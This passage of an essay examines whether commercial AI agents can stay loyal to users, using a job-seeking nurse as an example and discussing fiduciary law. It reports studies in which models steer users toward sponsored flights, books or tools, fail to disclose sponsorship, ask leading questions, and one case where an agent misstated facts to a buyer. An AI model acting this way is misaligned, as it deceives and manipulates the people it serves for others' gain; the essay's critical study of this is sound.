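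Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) tested how well models support people's control over their own lives, and found low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models did best in total but worst at avoiding manipulation of the user's values. The models tested are now old, so newer ones may rank differently.

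One of OpenAI's rules requires every agreed scope to include a time limit, after which the model stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. The nurse's agent would therefore have to ask her, perhaps every three months, whether she still wants it to look and what she now means by "better". If the evening course has changed her mind about intensive care, she can tell it then.

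## Can an agent be loyal when others pay its maker?

An agent can know exactly what its user wants and still recommend something else because another party pays the agent's maker when the user accepts the recommendation. The user may not be able to tell this from an honest mistake.

### A commission that looks like a misreading

Suppose the nurse's agent has found two posts for her. A daytime post at the local hospital is worth 10 to her, and the hospital pays nothing for introductions. A post at a nursing home, with rotating nights, is worth 8, and the nursing home pays the agent's maker a commission of 5 if she accepts. The agent ranks posts by

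(value to the user) + w × (commission)

where w is the weight it gives the commission. The hospital post scores 10 and the nursing-home post scores 8 + 5w, so the nursing home comes first once w exceeds 0.4.

The nurse sees only the winning job, with a note that it pays well, and she did once say that she wanted more money. An agent that ignored commissions would have sent her the same message if it had wrongly valued the hospital post at 7, so she can't tell whether a commission swayed the agent or it misjudged what she wanted.

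A small w limits her loss on each choice, because the agent never gives up more of her value than w times the difference in commission. With w at 0.1 and commissions of up to 5, she loses at most 0.5. But among a thousand vacancies, several are probably within 0.5 of the best one, and the agent will tend to put those that pay a commission at the top.

An auditor with access to the agent could run the same search twice, moving the commission from one job to the other for the second run. If the recommendation follows the commission, the agent did not simply misjudge what the nurse wanted. Counting which employers an agent favours gives weaker evidence of the commission's influence. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that language models overwhelmingly chose well-known brands when products were otherwise identical, although no brand was paying. The preference disappeared when the products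 differed in quality.

### Models with a sponsor

A maker can get a similar effect without writing w into a program, by adding a sentence to the model's standing instructions. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 23 models. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a travel company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged it to favour those airlines but did not order it to. It then chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

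Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 28% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in 83%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In another experiment, the user had already chosen a flight from an airline that paid nothing. The models never gave false facts about either flight, but when they mentioned a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

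Wu and colleagues also modelled the choice as a weighted sum of the user's and the company's benefit, like the formula above. The models responded less consistently to the size of the commission than to what the fare meant for the user's finances. They therefore seemed to favour any sponsor by a fixed amount, although models that nearly always chose the sponsor could hardly choose it more often when the commission rose. Telling a model to serve only the customer did not reliably help. Given such instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often chose the sponsor more than 90% of the time.

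View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the researchers told the models to treat some flights as sponsored, so the results show only that models follow instructions. It adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best one. Both points are fair. The experiment is no evidence that ChatGPT or Claude steers its customers today, but it does show that a maker could get them to do so with little effort.

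An equally simple defence may be to ask for a neutral comparison table first. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on twelve models, mostly newer ones. When the user began with that request, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 53% to zero across two from OpenAI. The nurse could put the request in her mandate. However, the tested models had only two flights to compare, while her agent would decide which of ninety-five vacancies to include in the table.

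Maier and colleagues found no such remedy for harmful products. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000 replies to a user in financial distress, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

### Steering through questions, tools and marketplaces

A maker can also influence what the agent asks, without changing how it ranks products. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), one model asked a simulated shopper a question, and another recommended a product without knowing who the sponsor was. In one example, the question was whether comfort or battery life mattered more. Two shoppers truthfully answered "comfort", though one cared most about a third feature that the question left out. The second model recommended the more comfortable headphones to both, which was the wrong choice for the shopper who cared most about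 the third feature.

When Li told the questioner to leave out the rival product's main strength, the share of sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70% over 40 cases. A milder instruction to remain helpful, which also mentioned the sponsor, had no effect. The test was small and its shoppers were invented, but it shows why checking the final recommendation is not enough. A model that reviewed 20 of the manipulated conversations judged every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. The nurse's agent could steer her in the same way by asking whether she prefers high pay or a short commute and leaving out sleeping at night, which she wants most.

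Makers may also favour their own products, even without an outside sponsor. *The Quiet Bundling*, a blog post reporting experiments with coding agents, found that when free to choose, Claude Code chose Anthropic's software tools more than 80% of the time and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the researchers said that OpenAI's tools were better, Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time. The same Claude model without Claude Code's instructions chose Anthropic's tools only 16% of the time. The bias therefore came mostly from the product built around the model, so testing the model alone may reveal little about the agent that people use.

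A marketplace may have a stake in what an agent buys even if the agent's maker has none. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine simulated marketplaces where exactly one product best met each request. Agents from five model families bought that product in 78.6% of runs when the marketplace was neutral, but in only 17.3% when it used common sales techniques such as paid placement, fees added late and urgent messages. More reasoning helped in a small shop, but in a catalogue of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 90% to zero because it never went past the first of 88 pages. It recovered to 80% when the researchers made it identify the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying.

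An earlier experiment in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that agents were less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored", but more likely to choose products in the top row of the page or with an "Overall Pick" badge. A jobs board could therefore influence the nurse's agent more by selling places at the top of the page than by selling labelled advertisements.

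Labels seem to help people less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a real e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that tried to persuade them, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and fewer than one in ten could identify what the chatbot was promoting.

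People who had been persuaded to choose a book were about as likely as the others to keep it when offered a dollar instead. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were probably no worse than the others on average. The nurse's case is harder, because an employer that struggles to fill a post has more reason to pay a commission.

### How Muse, dots and Instinct earn money

Meta describes Muse as free for most of what people need, with subscriptions for those who want more. In *Meta's Muse $20 vs $100 AI plans*, Ghosh reports that the paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month. He cites an estimate that even five million subscribers at the lower price would bring in only about 0.5% of Meta's annual revenue. Advertising accounts for 98% of that revenue.

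Meta expects to earn more from sales. International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* quotes Zuckerberg as saying in September that "over time we will profit by taking a small fee from transactions". According to Sunny K S (2026) in *Meta's Muse AI*, Zuckerberg told investors in October that he expected businesses to pay these fees and that Meta would start earning from Muse sooner than it usually does with a new product. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said the company was also considering a fee when Muse saves its user money.

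Meta says that Muse does not share a person's conversations, or the data on its virtual machine, with Meta's advertising systems. This promise does not cover whether a seller's fee may affect what Muse recommends.

ChatGPT's Plus subscribers pay nothing extra for dots, Ortiz reports, but OpenAI also sells advertising and began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The marketing company Goodie reports that the ads appear below the answer, under a principle OpenAI calls "answer independence". Users can easily see that separation on a page of text, but when a dot books one hotel, there is no separate place for an ad, and the user has to trust that no advertiser influenced the choice.

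Instinct had raised $1.4 billion by October, according to Hindustan Times. Its founder expects most online spending to pass through personal agents eventually, so transaction fees would presumably appeal to Instinct too. Amazon, which earns much of its profit by showing advertisements to shoppers, blocks both Instinct and Muse. Such a block can distort a search even when w is zero. If the region's main jobs board blocked the nurse's agent, the agent would have to choose the five best posts from an incomplete list.

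Each source of income gives the maker a different reason to depart from the user's interest.

| Source of income | Where it is used or planned | What it may encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Muse and dots | Keeping the user subscribed, for example by never finishing the job search |
| Fee from the seller | Planned for Muse | Buying instead of waiting, and choosing sellers that pay |
| Share of the user's savings | Under consideration for Muse | The lowest price, even if the product is worse |
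| Advertising | ChatGPT, and most of Meta's business | Holding the user's attention and favouring advertisers |

Charging every seller the same fee can reduce the conflict, because the fee then cannot change how an agent ranks them. It would still bias the agent against options that pay nothing, such as repairing an old coat. A percentage fee also favours expensive options. At 2%, the maker earns $30 on a $1,500 flight and $12 on a $600 flight.

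### The duty of loyalty

Human agents have faced similar temptations for centuries. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, called the principal, under that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent may not take payment from the other side, act for it, or use the principal's confidential information for personal gain. This is a fiduciary duty, the kind that trustees owe to beneficiaries and lawyers owe to clients.

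The principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but only if the agent discloses the facts that would reasonably affect her judgement and deals with her fairly. A line such as "We may receive commissions from partners" in the middle of a long contract might not be enough. The nurse would want to know that the nursing home was paying and the hospital was not.

Courts can also take away the secret payment. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), a company had negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of investors, who paid €211.5 million. The company had also taken €10 million from the seller without properly telling the investors. The UK Supreme Court held that the €10 million belonged to the investors. Under a rule like this, nobody has to measure w, because a maker that has to hand over its commission gains nothing by favouring the nursing home.

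However, the duty binds only someone who has taken it on. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the same court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders owed those customers no duty of loyalty. The dealers were plainly pursuing their own interests as sellers. One customer still won under a separate law on unfair credit, partly because the commission was 55% of the cost of his loan.

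Meta markets Muse as an agent that negotiates on a person's behalf, which suggests that Meta is more like the hotel negotiator than the car dealer, though its terms of service could contradict this. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so the software itself can't owe the duty, and any duty would have to fall on the company.

Meta may also end up on both sides of a deal. It has released Muse for Small Business, which talks to customers for a company, and Zuckerberg expects users' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents. Owens and Law (2026) point out in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that one estate agent cannot represent both a seller who wants a high price and a buyer who wants a low one. If Meta runs both the nurse's agent and the clinic's agent it negotiates with, Meta has the same problem unless it keeps the two strictly apart.

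### Proposals for loyal AI

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending fiduciary duties to technology companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that people have to trust these companies with information, much as they trust doctors and lawyers, and can't easily check what the companies do with it. The companies should therefore owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He accepted that they could make money from users' data, but said they should not invite users' trust and then use the data against them.

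*AI Loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to the design of AI systems. It calls a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones visible, and put users' interests first. The paper considers ways to encourage this, from market competition to strict regulation. Competition would reward loyalty only if users could recognise it, and the experiment with e-books suggests that most can't.

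*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure in which the designer studies the setting, identifies the system's principals, and assesses their best interests. The system must then be loyal to those interests and pursue them with suitable care. For the nurse's agent, the principal is the nurse, not the hospital. But assessing her best interests raises the philosophical problems about well-being, so even a perfectly loyal agent could misjudge them and send her to the wrong job.

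Loyal Agents, a project of Stanford researchers and the American organisation Consumer Reports, works on the technical and legal foundations for agents that serve consumers. Owens and Law want legislators to go further and impose the duties of human agents on AI agents. They expect companies to object that they can't guarantee loyal behaviour because their models are too complex, and reply that this would be a reason not to release the agents.

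### Can a company serve users and shareholders?

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Facebook earned nearly all its money from targeted advertising, so it profited when users spent more time on the site and revealed more about themselves. Khan and Pozen argued that a strong duty to users would require Facebook to give up that business, while a weak one would change little and make the company look more trustworthy than it was. They also feared that the proposal would distract from structural reforms, such as breaking up dominant companies.

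Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must obey the law even when this reduces profits. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors could comply without betraying shareholders, as they already do with pollution limits. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), Andrew Tuch added that shareholder-owned companies in other industries already owe fiduciary duties to their clients.

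Investment advice is an example. In 2017, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that registered "robo-advisers", which manage investments largely through software, owe clients the same fiduciary duty as other registered advisers. So the two duties can coexist in law, even when software does much of the work.

The economic half of the objection is harder to answer. A client pays an investment adviser to manage her money, whereas Meta gives most people Muse for free and hopes to earn money from sellers. A strict duty of loyalty might forbid the fee from sellers that Meta's plan depends on, or at least require the user's informed consent to it. The duty would be easier to impose on a subscription service, although a subscription also gives the maker a reason to let the nurse's job search drag on.

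### What the law requires in late 2026

Existing law deals mainly with deception. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Wu and colleagues explain that these include presenting a ranking as objective while hiding that it depends on payment. If Muse told the nurse that a post was the best match but hid that the employer had paid for that ranking, Meta could be breaking this law. EU consumer law also bans search results that hide paid rankings, though a single recommendation from an agent may not count as a search result.

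The EU's AI Act also prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. An agent that does a slightly worse job for its user might not cause enough harm to fall under the ban.

Disclosure rules may protect people less than legislators hope, since a clear label made little difference to the e-book buyers. The rules could work better when a person's own agent reads the label, as Allouah and colleagues' results suggest, but only if that agent's maker takes no share of the sale.

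None of these rules imposes a general duty on the makers of personal agents to put their users first. The proposals by Balkin, Aguirre, Benthall and others are not law, except where an existing duty applies, as it does to registered investment advisers. Yet an agent's actions may bind its user. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

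The rules can also vary by trade. British law generally forbids employment agencies to charge people for finding them work. This protects job-seekers from fees, but the agency that would usually help the nurse find a job is therefore paid by employers.

### Honesty towards everyone else

Loyalty to the nurse does not entitle her agent to lie for her. Under agency law, a human agent who defrauds someone is personally liable, even if the fraud was meant to help the principal. Software can't pay damages, so responsibility falls on a person or a company. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer after its chatbot promised a refund that the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

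An honest agent can still keep some information private. The nurse's agent need not tell a hospital that she would accept 3% less, but it may not raise her pay by 3% by inventing a rival offer. Claude's constitution similarly says the model should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Muse failed to meet this standard when it told the keyboard's buyer that Robb was at home, whether or not it knew the statement was false.

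A recruiter may also want to know whether a message comes from the nurse or from her software. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It is far from obvious when an agent writes in the nurse's style from her own email account.

Agents can burden other people without saying anything false. An agent might reserve tables at ten restaurants so that its user can choose on the night, leaving nine tables empty. Hindustan Times reports that Instinct won over some restaurant-booking companies by agreeing to stop its agents from making large numbers of reservations and cancelling all but one. Job applications could cause the same trouble. If 500 nurses' agents each apply for 40 posts, hospitals receive 20,000 applications, although each nurse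 can take only one job. Recruiters would have good reason to ignore applications from agents, including those for posts that a nurse really wanted.
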